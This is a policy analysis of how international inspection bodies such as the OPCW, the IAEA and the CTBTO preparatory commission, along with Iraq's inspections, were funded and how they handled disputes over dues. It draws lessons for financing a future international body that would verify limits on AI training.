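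The International Court of Justice's 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory offers a better answer to the argument from Article 12. The Court observed that the Assembly and the Council increasingly dealt with the same matters in parallel, and it considered this practice consistent with Article 12. The presumption of validity in the Court's 1962 opinion also favours the Mechanism, since the Mechanism's work plainly serves one of the UN's purposes.

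The objection about consent is stronger. The 1962 opinion made the use of UN investigative bodies depend on the consent of the states concerned, which would count against sending investigators into Syria uninvited. But the Mechanism, based in Geneva, can work with evidence from outside Syria and assist courts that already have jurisdiction under their own countries' laws, all without exercising authority on Syrian territory. The Assembly has not asked the Court about the Mechanism, so the legal dispute remains formally open.

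Syria's proposal that supporters should pay would make funding voluntary for any contested UN activity, the outcome Fitzmaurice warned about in 1962.

### A power to charge, but not to enter

The Assembly could hold Syria liable for part of the Mechanism's costs but could not force it to admit the Mechanism's investigators, because a request to cooperate with an investigation is normally only a recommendation. In April 2024, more than seven years after the Mechanism was created, Latvia's delegate expressed regret that Syria still refused to cooperate.

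The Mechanism still had plenty of work. By then it had received 367 requests for help from 16 jurisdictions, relating to 271 investigations, and had assisted with 254 of the requests. It supported the French investigation that led to a trial in Paris of three senior Syrian intelligence officials. In Germany, its evidence helped prosecutors add war crimes to the charges against a Syrian suspect. Many potential witnesses had left Syria, and more than 200,000 people from Syria were living in the Nordic and Baltic states alone.

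Some evidence about AI development can also be collected outside the country where it takes place. Chip makers keep sales records, satellites can photograph large data centres, and employees sometimes leave and talk. The Assembly could create an office to collect this material and charge every member for it, whether or not the United States and China agreed. If the office cost as much as the Mechanism did in 2020, the United States would owe about $3.9 million a year at its current 22% share, and China would owe about $3.6 million.

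Such an office could not do most of the work of a verification body. A prosecutor has to prove that particular people committed particular crimes, and a few reliable witnesses and documents may be enough. Inspectors checking a limit on AI training have to show that nobody carried out a forbidden run anywhere, and they may be unable to show this if there is even one large data centre they can't enter.

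An AI verification body also has less time than a war crimes investigation. Evidence of a war crime can still support a conviction ten years later, but a verification body has to detect a forbidden training run before the developer finishes it or uses the model. Later evidence could justify a penalty, but it would come too late to prevent the run.

Creating a body over a state's objections may even make access harder. Syria cited the lack of consultation as a reason to reject the Mechanism, and an American or Chinese government could reject AI inspectors for the same reason. The founders might therefore have the Assembly fund an office that gathers evidence from outside, and use a separate treaty to give inspectors the right to enter data centres in the states that join. If the office found signs of a forbidden training run in a state that had not joined, it could publish them, but the inspectors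 would still need that state's permission to check.

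## The chemical weapons inspectorate and its disputed attribution team

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have the right of entry that the UN's Syria evidence mechanism lacked. The OPCW is independent of the UN, has 193 member states, and checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned the weapons completely since 1997. About 500 staff verify what members declare, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*. In 2018 members voted to give the organisation the new task of naming the people responsible for chemical attacks, and Russia refused to pay for it. An AI verification body would face the same dispute if its members later wanted to give it a task its founding treaty did not clearly mention.

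### How members share the cost

The convention requires members to pay on the UN scale, adjusted for differences in membership. The OPCW and the UN each have 193 members, but not the same ones. The Holy See, Palestine, Niue and the Cook Islands belong only to the OPCW, while Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan belong only to the UN. To make up for the missing shares, the OPCW raises most members' rates by about 1%, but the American rate stays at 22%.

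For 2026, the United States owes €17.6 million, China €16.2 million and Russia €1.7 million, according to the OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025). The smallest bill is €800. The adjustment for absent states is tiny because those states would owe little. If the United States and China stayed out of an AI treaty that used this method, the other members' rates would have to rise by more than 70%.

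Every member has one vote in the Conference of the States Parties, which adopts the budget. Under the convention, members should decide matters of substance by consensus if they can. If they cannot, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours while talks continue. The proposal then needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, so no member has a veto. The penalty for arrears is nearly the same as under Article 19 of the UN Charter, including the two-year limit.

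### States that hold chemical weapons pay for their destruction

The convention makes one large exception to cost sharing. A state that has chemical weapons must pay to destroy them. It must also pay for the inspectors who monitor their storage and destruction, unless the OPCW's elected 41-member Executive Council decides otherwise. OPCW members accepted this rule when they joined, whereas the Security Council imposed the cost of inspections on Iraq after a war.

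The rule now brings in very little because members have finished destroying the stockpiles they declared. The United States destroyed the last of them in 2023. The OPCW (2025) expected €247,835 in reimbursements for 2026, out of a budget of €82.9 million. Some older weapons remain, including those that Japan abandoned in China. Japan must provide all the money and equipment to destroy them, and inspectors visited the sites 12 times in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025).

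Some states have fallen behind on these reimbursements too, and the rule is of little use when the responsible state is poor or in ruins. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, inspectors and the new Syrian authorities found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons. In November 2025, members agreed to pay for the OPCW's mission in Syria mainly through voluntary contributions and set up a special fund for it with €438,498 of leftover money.

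The convention charges whoever creates the danger only in the case of weapons that a state may not keep, though the founders of an AI verification body might like to apply the principle more widely. The OPCW also inspects ordinary chemical plants, with 210 inspections planned for 2026, and all members share the cost because the plants are legal. Most data centres would also be legal under an AI agreement, so shared dues are the closer precedent. The possessor rule would fit a narrower case, such as a state that has to dismantle a data centre larger than the agreement allows.

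### How the OPCW came to name attackers

For most of its history the OPCW could confirm that someone had used a chemical weapon but could not name the attacker. In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's agreement, created a joint UN–OPCW team to identify the attackers in Syria. The team held the Syrian government responsible for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the team's mandate in November 2017.

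Supporters of the investigations then turned to the OPCW, where Russia had no veto, much as the General Assembly had taken over from a blocked Security Council during the Suez crisis. At a special session in June 2018, members voted 82 to 24 to have OPCW staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The organisation set up the Investigation and Identification Team for this.

The team published its first report in April 2020. It attributed three attacks in March 2017 to Syrian air force officers, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2021), an American think tank. Russia denounced the findings.

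### From consensus to votes, and back

The dispute over money began in the Executive Council, which reviews the draft budget and normally approves it by consensus. The draft for 2019 included money for the attribution team, some of it left over from 2016. The Council passed it in November 2018 by 29 votes to 3, with 7 abstentions (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*). Russia, China and Iran voted against. The convention requires two-thirds of all 41 Council members, or 28 votes, so the draft would have failed if two supporters had abstained.

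In the full Conference, Russia and China first proposed a working group to review the new task, which would have delayed the investigations. The proposal failed by 82 votes to 30, with India, Pakistan and South Africa among those in favour. Russia and Iran then proposed amendments to remove most of the team's funding. Members rejected those too and adopted the whole budget by 99 votes to 27, according to *Russia Blocks Consensus at CWC Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019).

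The next year's budget of almost €71 million passed more easily. Qantara's *Russia loses bid to block new Syria chemical weapons probe* reports that rejecting it might have left the entire organisation unable to operate. In 2021 members adopted their first two-year budget, with 18 abstentions, according to The Trench's *OPCW*.

| Budget | For | Against | Votes against needed to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
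| 2019 | 99 | 27 | 50 |
| 2020 | 106 | 19 | 54 |
| 2022–23 | 102 | 12 | 52 |
| 2026–27 | consensus | Russia dissociated itself | – |

Although the budget covered two years, members still disputed the second year's budget because they had to approve a revised version. In November 2022, Russia voted against the revision for 2023. Its ambassador objected both to the attribution team and to moving €2.13 million of leftover money into special funds (Shulgin, 2022, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*). Removing the team from the budget might therefore not have won Russia's vote.

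In November 2025 members returned to consensus on the 2026–27 budget, although Russia dissociated itself from the decision. The fall of the Assad government had probably made the team less contentious, since Syria's new leaders had no reason to protect the old ones. The budget was also frugal. In its *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), the United States supported "Zero Nominal Growth", meaning no increase to cover inflation.

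Russia still objected to the team. A month earlier, its ambassador had told the Council that identifying violators goes beyond the convention's mandate, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025).

### Does a member owe money for a power it says the treaty never gave?

Russia's legal case resembles Judge Winiarski's 1962 argument that unlawful spending creates no debt. Russia argues that the convention gives the OPCW no power to assign blame, and that the 2018 decision gave it a role that belongs exclusively to the Security Council. If so, members would owe money for ordinary inspections but not for the attribution team. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2022) also complained that NATO countries had forced the decision through by vote, and said the decision had turned the OPCW into a "kangaroo court for undesirable governments".

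The convention's rule on amendments supports this argument. An amendment fails if one member votes against it at the conference called to consider it. If attribution is a new power, it should have been added by an amendment that passed without any votes against, rather than by a two-thirds majority.

The majority treated attribution as a way to carry out the existing treaty. The convention bans the use of chemical weapons and lets the Conference act to ensure compliance. Its rules for investigating alleged attacks require inspectors to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons. The 2018 decision used similar wording when it told the staff to report information relevant to the weapons' origin. The team can name a perpetrator but cannot punish anyone, so the Security Council keeps its powers.

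Russia objects that only the Security Council may authorise an attribution team. Its acceptance of the joint team in 2015 is consistent with that objection, because the Council had authorised that team.

The majority has the better argument, though not an overwhelming one. A treaty body could hardly function if every member decided for itself which tasks were lawful and paid only for those. Still, naming the officers who used a weapon goes further than reporting where it came from. The convention allows the Conference or the Executive Council to ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, if the UN General Assembly agrees, but neither has done so over attribution.

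The founders of an AI verification body could avoid much of this argument by stating in the treaty whether inspectors may name violators. The question would seldom arise at a declared data centre, because everyone would know who runs it. It would matter more if inspectors had to work out who had trained a powerful model that no member had declared.

### What Russia withheld

The evidence that Russia withheld money comes mainly from Russian officials. In November 2019 Shulgin said that his country had paid its contribution "excluding those funds" meant for attribution and would keep paying for conventional work, according to TASS's *Russia refuses to finance OPCW's attributive mechanism*. 1lurer (2023), an Armenian news site, quoted Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova as saying that Russia and "some of our partners", whom she did not name, would continue to withhold the team's share.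 Russia has no obvious reason to admit repeatedly to a debt that did not exist, though its officials may exaggerate their defiance for an audience at home.

The OPCW's budget decision for 2026–27 makes no exception for members that object to a particular activity. It stresses that members should pay "in full, and without conditions", and calls on 32 members in arrears to pay at once or propose a payment plan. It does not name the 32 or distinguish members that refuse to pay from those that cannot. Under these rules, any part of its contribution that Russia withholds remains a debt.

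Russia's debt is probably small. Human Rights Watch put the team's funding in the 2019 budget at about €2 million. Russia's share at the time was about 2.4%, or roughly €48,000 a year of the team's funding. If the team's cost stayed near that level and Russia withheld nothing else, Russia would lose its vote after about 70 years.

Russia's refusal to pay also had little effect on the attribution team. The OPCW pools members' dues, so a shortfall of €48,000 does not have to come out of the team's budget. If the OPCW spread the shortfall across all its work, the inspections Russia supported would have lost slightly more money than the team it opposed.

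The OPCW can also use money that Russia has already paid. When dues arrive too late to spend in the year they were meant for, they become part of a cash surplus. Under the financial rules, the surplus should go back to members, but the Conference can decide to keep it for a special purpose. When it put part of the 2016 surplus towards attribution, that money included Russia's share. Shulgin argued in 2022 that without a consensus each member should decide what happens to its own share. His point about the rules was reasonable, since a provision for exceptional cases had become routine. But the OPCW could hardly use the surplus for anything if it had to ask 193 governments separately.

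### Regular dues and gifts

The attribution team received voluntary contributions as well as regular dues. In November 2018 Denmark pledged €80,000, Sweden 2 million kronor and Britain £1 million for its investigations. These pledges totalled about €1.4 million at the exchange rates of the time, more than two-thirds of what Human Rights Watch said the team would get from the 2019 budget. The Council of the European Union later funded a separate programme to support the OPCW's investigative work, and extended the programme in 2026.

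Supporters could therefore probably have paid for the team's first year themselves and avoided the budget votes. But relying on gifts from governments that had already accused Syria would have given Russia another reason to call the team biased. Regular dues also committed the whole membership to paying for the team after the first donors lost interest.

By 2022 the regular budget included the disputed team. Yet in a 2025 decision, members left donors to fund most of the mission to deal with Syria's remaining chemical weapons, even though Syria's new government wanted the mission. The decision also encouraged members to bring all core activities into the regular budget gradually, "insofar as practicable".

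### Why it is hard to refuse one part of a budget

The Conference adopts the OPCW's programme and budget together. A state that dislikes one activity can propose an amendment to remove it, but if that fails it must accept the whole budget or vote against inspections it may value. In 2018 Georgy Kalamanov, a Russian deputy minister, assured the Conference that his country was "not trying to 'kill' the budget". Some members that disliked attribution probably abstained because they did not want to be responsible for closing the organisation. In 2021 some members asked for separate votes on the programme and the budget, which would have made it easier to oppose an activity without threatening staff salaries.

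A single budget can therefore protect a disputed function as long as most members want the rest of the work to continue. An AI verification body could use one to protect unannounced inspections or an office that investigates undeclared training runs. But it is a risky way to fund something most members dislike, because a third of the votes would be enough to block the whole budget.

OPCW members also reached consensus less often. In 2018 China complained that supporters had "forced" the budget to a vote, and warned that this could harm the organisation's work. Days later, the five-yearly conference to review the convention ended without an agreed document for the first time. The next one, in 2023, also produced none, and Russia and its partners objected to passages about the attribution team, among other things, according to the FDD (2023). In 2025 a Chinese diplomat said members were talking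 to each other less and calling for votes more often (China Daily, 2025).

The budget dispute was only one cause of the disagreement among members. Syria had used chemical weapons, and Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. Members would have struggled to agree on much even if donors had paid for the whole team.

Russia has meanwhile lost influence over the budget at an earlier stage, in the Executive Council. It missed re-election by one vote in 2023, and by November 2026 its support had fallen from 65 votes to 46, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Its absence makes draft budgets easier to approve but gives Russia less reason to compromise. The dispute may also come to involve Russia's own forces. Britain, which blames them for the use of toxic chemicals in Ukraine, asked the OPCW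 in November 2026 to identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

### The American shortfall of 2026

The OPCW's worst financial crisis came from the United States, which had supported both the attribution team and the latest budget. By October 2026 it had paid only 20% of its dues for the year, according to an expert quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. The unpaid amount was about €14 million, nearly 300 times Russia's estimated annual share of the attribution team's costs.

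On 23 November the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organisation was missing a quarter of its budget (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). She put the gap at about €20 million and had asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*. The pause covered deployments to Syria and some training. Delegates were due to discuss changes to the 2027 budget on the afternoon of 23 November.

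Donors could not easily fill the gap. Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 that month, but for particular purposes such as training and the Syria mission, according to El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027.. اعرف السبب*. The pause included activities that voluntary contributions partly funded, so a mission could stop even after a government gave money for it, because the rest of the budget had run out.

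The OPCW had already spent its €8 million reserve. Members had set a target of €8 million to €9 million for this working capital fund, which would cover about five weeks of spending but only about half of the American bill. An AI verification body that also depended on one country for 22% of its dues would need a reserve of nearly three months' spending to cover a year without that country's money.

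## Nuclear inspection and test-ban monitoring

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) depends on its largest payers even more than the OPCW does. The United States and China together owe 45% of its annual budget. The IAEA checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and politicians often cite it as the model for an AI inspectorate. But an AI verification body would start in a position closer to that of the preparatory commission for the nuclear test-ban treaty. The commission has collected compulsory dues for almost 30 years to build a monitoring system, although the treaty is still not in force.

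### How the IAEA divides the cost of inspections

The IAEA calls its inspection system safeguards. About 800 inspectors carry out almost 3,000 field checks each year, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a September 2026 Korea Times article by John Carlson and John Tilemann. Tilemann was chief of staff to two former heads of the agency.

The IAEA's regular budget includes safeguards, but the agency calculates members' shares of safeguards costs separately. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) proposed charging members €439.0 million for 2026, with €172.4 million for safeguards and €266.6 million for everything else, such as nuclear safety. The safeguards money comes to about €57,000 for each check in the field, including the laboratories, equipment and office staff that support it.

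The IAEA bases members' contributions on the UN scale but sets the American rate at 25% instead of 22%. It therefore multiplies most other members' rates by 0.96196, which lowers them by about 4%. The three extra points cost the United States about €13 million a year. The founders of an AI verification body could likewise adopt the UN scale without its 22% ceiling.

Each member pays its adjusted rate, called the base rate, on the non-safeguards part of the budget. For safeguards, the IAEA gives some poorer members a discount known as shielding, and 32 "unshielded" members cover the difference. Members began phasing out the discount in 2006, dividing the shielded countries into four categories with between 7 and 25 years to reach the full base rate. Three categories have now reached it. Countries in the fourth pay 88% of their base rate in 2026 and should reach 100% in 2032.

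As an example, take a country in the fourth category whose UN rate is 0.1%:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.1% × 0.96196 | 0.0962% |
| Share of non-safeguards costs | 0.0962% × €266.6 million | €256,400 |
| Full share of safeguards | 0.0962% × €172.4 million | €165,900 |
| Shielded share of safeguards | €165,900 × 88% | €146,000 |
| Total bill | €256,400 + €146,000 | €402,400 |

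The IAEA's shielding discount now saves this country about €19,900, or just under 5% of its bill. An AI verification body could offer a similar discount to states with few AI chips. But the IAEA will have taken 26 years to withdraw its discount completely. The 122 countries it still classes as shielded make up about two-thirds of its members, so ending the discount without their agreement would have been hard. Founders who want a temporary discount should put the end date in the treaty.

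Some members resent paying for safeguards at all. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained in July that the IAEA spends most of its regular budget on safeguards, while help for developing countries depends on voluntary contributions. Safeguards account for only 39% of the proposed 2026 assessment, but the complaint about priorities doesn't depend on the exact figure.

An AI agency could face the same complaint if it promised members benefits as well as inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency that would both monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. States without large data centres would probably care more about the benefits. If compulsory dues paid only for the inspections, those states would have a good reason to vote against the budget.

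### Late payment at the IAEA

IAEA members must pay their dues by 1 January or within 30 days of the IAEA's request, whichever is later. They lose their vote when they are more than two years in arrears. Carlson and Tilemann think this penalty has been enough to prevent long defaults, but it does not stop members from paying many months late.

In September 2023 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency would run out of money within a month. Members owed more than €200 million and 44% were in arrears, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. Grossi thanked the American ambassador for letting the agency use some money "in a creative way" to get through that month. The inspectorate was relying on a favour from one of the governments it serves, which regular dues should prevent.

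The problem returned two years later. In November 2025 Grossi described a "serious liquidity situation" caused by late payments, according to *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025). *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, on the agency's accounts for 2025, put unpaid dues at €124.2 million, nearly a third of that year's total assessment. By June 2026 the IAEA could cover its operations only until mid-August, and more than half its members had not paid, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

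In September Carlson and Tilemann wrote that the crisis was continuing and blamed late payment by the United States and China. They called the delays "bullying behaviour" that could influence the agency's priorities. That phrase may overstate the two states' intent, since China also pays its UN dues late and the US financial year causes some of the American delays. Whatever the reason, late payment forces the inspectorate to postpone or cancel planned work.

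### What decades of flat budgets did

Large contributors have held down the IAEA's budget as well as paying their contributions late. Carlson and Tilemann trace this policy of restraint to the Geneva Group, a mostly Western group of major payers that has met since the 1960s to limit spending by international organisations. In the 1980s the group began to press for "zero real growth", under which a budget rises only with inflation. It later moved to "zero nominal growth", a stricter policy that the United States supported for the OPCW in 2025.

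With inflation of 2.5% a year, a budget fixed in nominal terms loses about 22% of its purchasing power in ten years, while one that rises with inflation loses none. During the decades when these policies applied, the IAEA gained members and took on difficult inspections in Iraq and Iran.

The IAEA filled part of the gap with voluntary contributions. Its plan for 2026–27 includes €4.4 million of savings to spend on other work and lists activities that the agency says the regular budget cannot fund. By the IAEA's breakdown, the operating part of the regular budget provides only 57% of the planned total, so the rest has to come from elsewhere.

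Flat budgets therefore gave the largest payers more control than their votes did. A government could refuse to increase everyone's dues and then donate to the programmes it considered vital. Carlson and Tilemann warn that such donations can weaken the agency's neutrality and give donors too much influence over its work. The United States has long been a major donor, and China has become a significant one.

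### Monitoring the Iran agreement

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran depended on this mixture of dues and donations. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and the IAEA had to monitor those limits on top of its ordinary inspections. The agency estimated that the extra work would cost €9.2 million a year, and voluntary contributions paid for a substantial part of it.

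The €9.2 million a year is a small sum for an inspectorate of this size, about 5% of the safeguards budget proposed for 2026. If members had shared all of it at their base rates, the United States would have owed €2.3 million a year. But when a budget cannot grow, the money has to come from another programme. Asking donors was easier than arguing over which programme to cut, although it meant that monitoring a long agreement depended partly on pledges that governments had to renew.

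There is little sign that a shortage of donations ended the monitoring, and more money would not have given the inspectors access. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later restricted the inspectors' access. After the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the inspectors had to leave the country. They have since continued to inspect the Russian-supplied power plant at Bushehr, but according to a text before the agency's Board in 2026, they had been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium for nearly a year (IAEA (2026)).

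The disputes over neutrality were mostly about law too. In June 2026 the Russian Federation (2026), also speaking for China and Iran, told the Board that the Security Council resolution behind the agreement had expired on 18 October 2025, and that the Board should stop discussing it. This objection did not depend on who paid for the inspectors. But the Western governments pressing Iran to comply were also able to fund the checks on it, and Iran probably saw a connection.

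Grossi told the same meeting that the agency was ready to verify a new agreement with Iran (IAEA (2026)). At the time, the agency had about two months' money left. An AI verification body could face the same problem if two rival governments reached a deal and asked it to start inspecting immediately. The governments could avoid this by paying the first year's costs into a special account when they sign, and by agreeing when the regular budget will start covering the costs.

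### Compulsory dues for a treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1996, but it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty is therefore not in force, although 179 other states have ratified it.

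The states that signed the treaty set up a preparatory commission in November 1996 so that the monitoring system would be ready in time. It is usually called the CTBTO, after the permanent organisation it is supposed to become. Its stations detect vibrations in the ground and sea, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. By June 2025 it had installed 301 of the 321 planned stations, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). Its budgets since 1997 totalled about $3.15 billion, of which around 80% went to verification.

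The commission can raise this money because states must start paying when they sign the treaty. Its founding resolution, reproduced by the CTBTO (2022), requires every signatory to pay each year according to the UN scale of assessments, adjusted for differences in membership. The commission can therefore bill the United States and China, although neither has ratified the treaty. India, Pakistan and North Korea owe nothing because they have not signed it.

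DiNanno, a critic of the treaty, argues in *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO* that the United States has no obligations under it and calls American payments "voluntary". He is right that signing a treaty is not the same as ratifying it. But the dues come from the resolution that created the commission, and the United States has remained a member and used what the commission provides. A government would have a more consistent case for owing nothing if it left the commission.

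Under the resolution, a signatory that has not paid in full within 365 days of receiving the bill loses its vote in the temporary body until it does. The permanent body will have the more familiar two-year limit once the treaty is in force, according to the treaty text on Nuke Watch.

For a long time, states paid most of their dues to the commission, which bills partly in dollars and partly in euros to reduce its exposure to exchange rates. By the end of 2024, it had collected 95.4% of that year's dollar dues and 93.4% of the euro dues. For 2025, the figures fell to 84.3% and 83.5%, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Only 104 of the 187 signatories had paid in full, and the shortfall was roughly $22 million on a budget of $139.3 million.

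Signatories also froze the 2026 budget at the 2025 level, although many stations are ageing. The commission has extended the life of major equipment, but it says it cannot keep running equipment past its useful life. Signatories gave up their claim to $12.4 million of an old cash surplus, and $9.9 million of this went to station upkeep. In May 2026, the *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session* (2026) warned that the freeze was adding to a backlog of technical work. It reported a slight improvement in payments but asked the commission to share its contingency plans for unpaid dues.

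Donations help a little. The European Union has given more than €36 million since 2006, but that averages less than €2 million a year, and no one has built a global network on donations of that size.

### The American refusal to fund on-site inspections

Sensors can detect a suspicious explosion, but inspectors may need to visit the site to establish whether it was nuclear. The treaty allows such visits only after it enters into force. Until then, the commission trains people, develops equipment and holds exercises.

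In 2001 George W. Bush's administration, which opposed the treaty, decided not to pay for this work because it doubted the inspections would be effective. The Washington Times (2007), which dates the decision to 2002, put the amount withheld at about $800,000 a year, out of American dues of about $23 million. The United States continued to support the monitoring stations.

In May 2007 the United States lost its vote in the commission. By then it owed $38 million, but only $4 million to $5 million of that could have come from its refusal to fund inspections. Most of the debt came from ordinary budget decisions. The State Department asked Congress for just $14 million in 2006, citing cuts across all its programmes. The next year it meant to ask for more but missed an internal deadline. Congress had approved $14 million, which would have been enough to keep the vote, but the government did not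 send it in time, and The Washington Times could not establish why.

Losing the vote did not trouble the treaty's opponents in the administration, who pointed out that the United States would still receive the monitoring data. Intelligence officials were more worried, because the commission could place stations in countries such as Iran and China, where the United States had no access of its own. One official also complained that the commission could not employ Americans until the government paid. The value of the monitoring data gave part of the American government a reason to argue for paying, even though its political leaders disliked the treaty.

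The payments later recovered. DiNanno, writing during the Biden administration, said the United States was fully funding the commission at $29 million a year, but some members of Congress still wanted American money to support only the monitoring system and not the office costs in Vienna. He objected that the United States pays to run its own stations while subsidising those of other countries. He suggested it might be the only country to do so, but the CTBTO says every country hosting one of the network's auxiliary earthquake stations is responsible for its upkeep.

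Inspection work continued despite the American refusal. At the end of 2025 the commission had 33 people in its inspection division, about a tenth of its staff. It planned a large field exercise in Namibia for 2026, the first of its kind since 2014, and Canada promised radiation imagers and money for temporary staff (CTBTO (2025)).

### Refusing one function and refusing the whole bill

The $800,000 was about 3.5% of the American dues and less than 1% of the commission's budget of about $100 million. Other members could cover that, or the commission could do slightly less. If the United States had paid nothing, the commission would have lost nearly a quarter of its income and might have had to stop building stations.

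A government that pays nothing is usually rejecting the organisation or withholding money to force a change, whereas one that refuses to fund a single function can remain a member, keep the benefits and say that it supports the rest. This makes partial refusal easier to defend at home and for other states to copy. States are likely to refuse funding for the most intrusive functions, as Russia did with the OPCW's attribution team. An AI verification body could lose money for surprise inspections while every member still paid for conferences and technical standards.

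The two kinds of arrears rule treat these refusals very differently:

| Rule | Member pays nothing | Member refuses 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year limit | vote lost after 2 years | vote lost after about 57 years |
| Full payment within 365 days | vote lost after 1 year | vote lost after 1 year |

The one-year rule seems better because it penalizes even a small refusal, but a member that has lost its vote over $800,000 loses nothing more by withholding the other $22 million. A graduated penalty would avoid this. Members could lose the right to vote on the budget after a small unpaid amount, lose their remaining votes after a larger one, and regain each right as they pay.

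It is also uncertain how firmly the commission applied its rule. As the resolution was worded, the United States should have lost its vote within about a year for withholding even $800,000, yet it kept the vote until 2007. The commission may have credited American payments in a way that delayed the penalty, or members may have preferred not to punish their largest contributor over a small sum.

### Building the tools before the treaty takes effect

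AI verification will need a long preparatory period, since Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they reviewed require years of research. States could pay for this period as they did for the test-ban commission. When they sign a treaty on AI development, they could also adopt a short resolution that creates a preparatory body and charges every signatory from the first year. Governments would then help pay for the research while waiting for their parliaments to ratify the treaty.

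The test-ban commission has been able to bill the United States and China ever since the treaty opened for signature because both signed it that day. A preparatory body for an AI treaty could not bill either country unless it signed. The founders therefore have a reason to make signing politically easy, perhaps by delaying the right to enter data centres until ratification.

An AI verification agreement should reward states that pay early. The test-ban treaty does this by deducting payments to the preparatory commission from what members will later owe the permanent organisation. Without such a rule, a government could save money by joining after others had paid for the development work.

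The list of 44 states is the part of the model to avoid. It was meant to bind every country with significant nuclear technology, but it let any one of them hold up the treaty indefinitely by refusing to ratify. A similar list for AI would probably include the United States and China, and if either refused, inspectors could train but not carry out inspections. If the treaty instead took effect after a set number of ratifications, inspections could begin in the states that had ratified. However, those states might be accepting limits that their strongest competitors had refused, and some would not ratify on those terms.

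A long wait is easier to finance when the tools are useful in the meantime. The test-ban network helped to confirm that North Korea's explosion in October 2006 was nuclear, and its data now support tsunami warnings. An AI preparatory body could test models for governments that ask, keep a register of chips whose owners agree to declare them, and practise inspections at data centres whose operators volunteer. Belfield's proposed agency would follow a similar order, starting with model testing and trying out data-centre inspections last. That order builds trust and gives members a return on their contributions, but it leaves the most contested function until last, giving an objecting state years to organise against it. The test-ban commission instead developed its sensors and inspection teams at the same time, so there were inspection staff and a budget line to defend.

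Belfield would also make access to advanced AI chips depend on taking part in the system. The founders could likewise deny chips to members that refuse to pay, which would hurt them far more than losing a vote. But this would not work against a country that makes its own chips or controls their export, most obviously the United States.

When cooperation is voluntary, a state may stop cooperating even after it has signed and paid. DiNanno reports that a Russian monitoring station shut down after a missile accident in 2019, and that China has often blocked data from stations on its territory. A preparatory body that installed monitoring devices in data centres would face the same risk, because an operator could disconnect them without breaking a treaty not yet in force.

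An AI verification body would have to keep replacing its monitoring tools. Building and upgrading the test-ban stations has cost about $558 million, or 18% of all the money budgeted since 1997, and replacing old equipment is now one of the test-ban commission's main financial worries. Earthquake sensors can last for many years, but AI chips change much faster, so a body that spent its whole budget on its first set of tools might find them obsolete before its treaty took effect.

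## Iraq, 1991–2003: inspections charged to the inspected state

The test-ban commission and the inspectorates for chemical and nuclear weapons bill all their members. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council instead charged Iraq alone for the weapons inspections there. It took more than five years to find a reliable way to collect the money. Iraqi oil then paid for inspections for roughly six years, but there were no inspectors in the country for nearly four of those years.

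### How Iraq became liable

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with it. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out early the next year. Resolution 687 of April 1991 set the ceasefire terms, which required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy them, and the IAEA took charge of the nuclear part. The inspectors could enter any site, and Iraq had to give them premises free of charge. According to the United Nations, Iraq's National Assembly accepted the terms, and its ruling council made them binding in Iraqi law.

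Two months later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 699 (1991)* made Iraq liable for the full cost of removing its banned weapons. The Council also encouraged other states to help with cash and equipment, and gave the secretary-general 30 days to recommend how Iraq could meet its obligation. All 15 members voted in favour.

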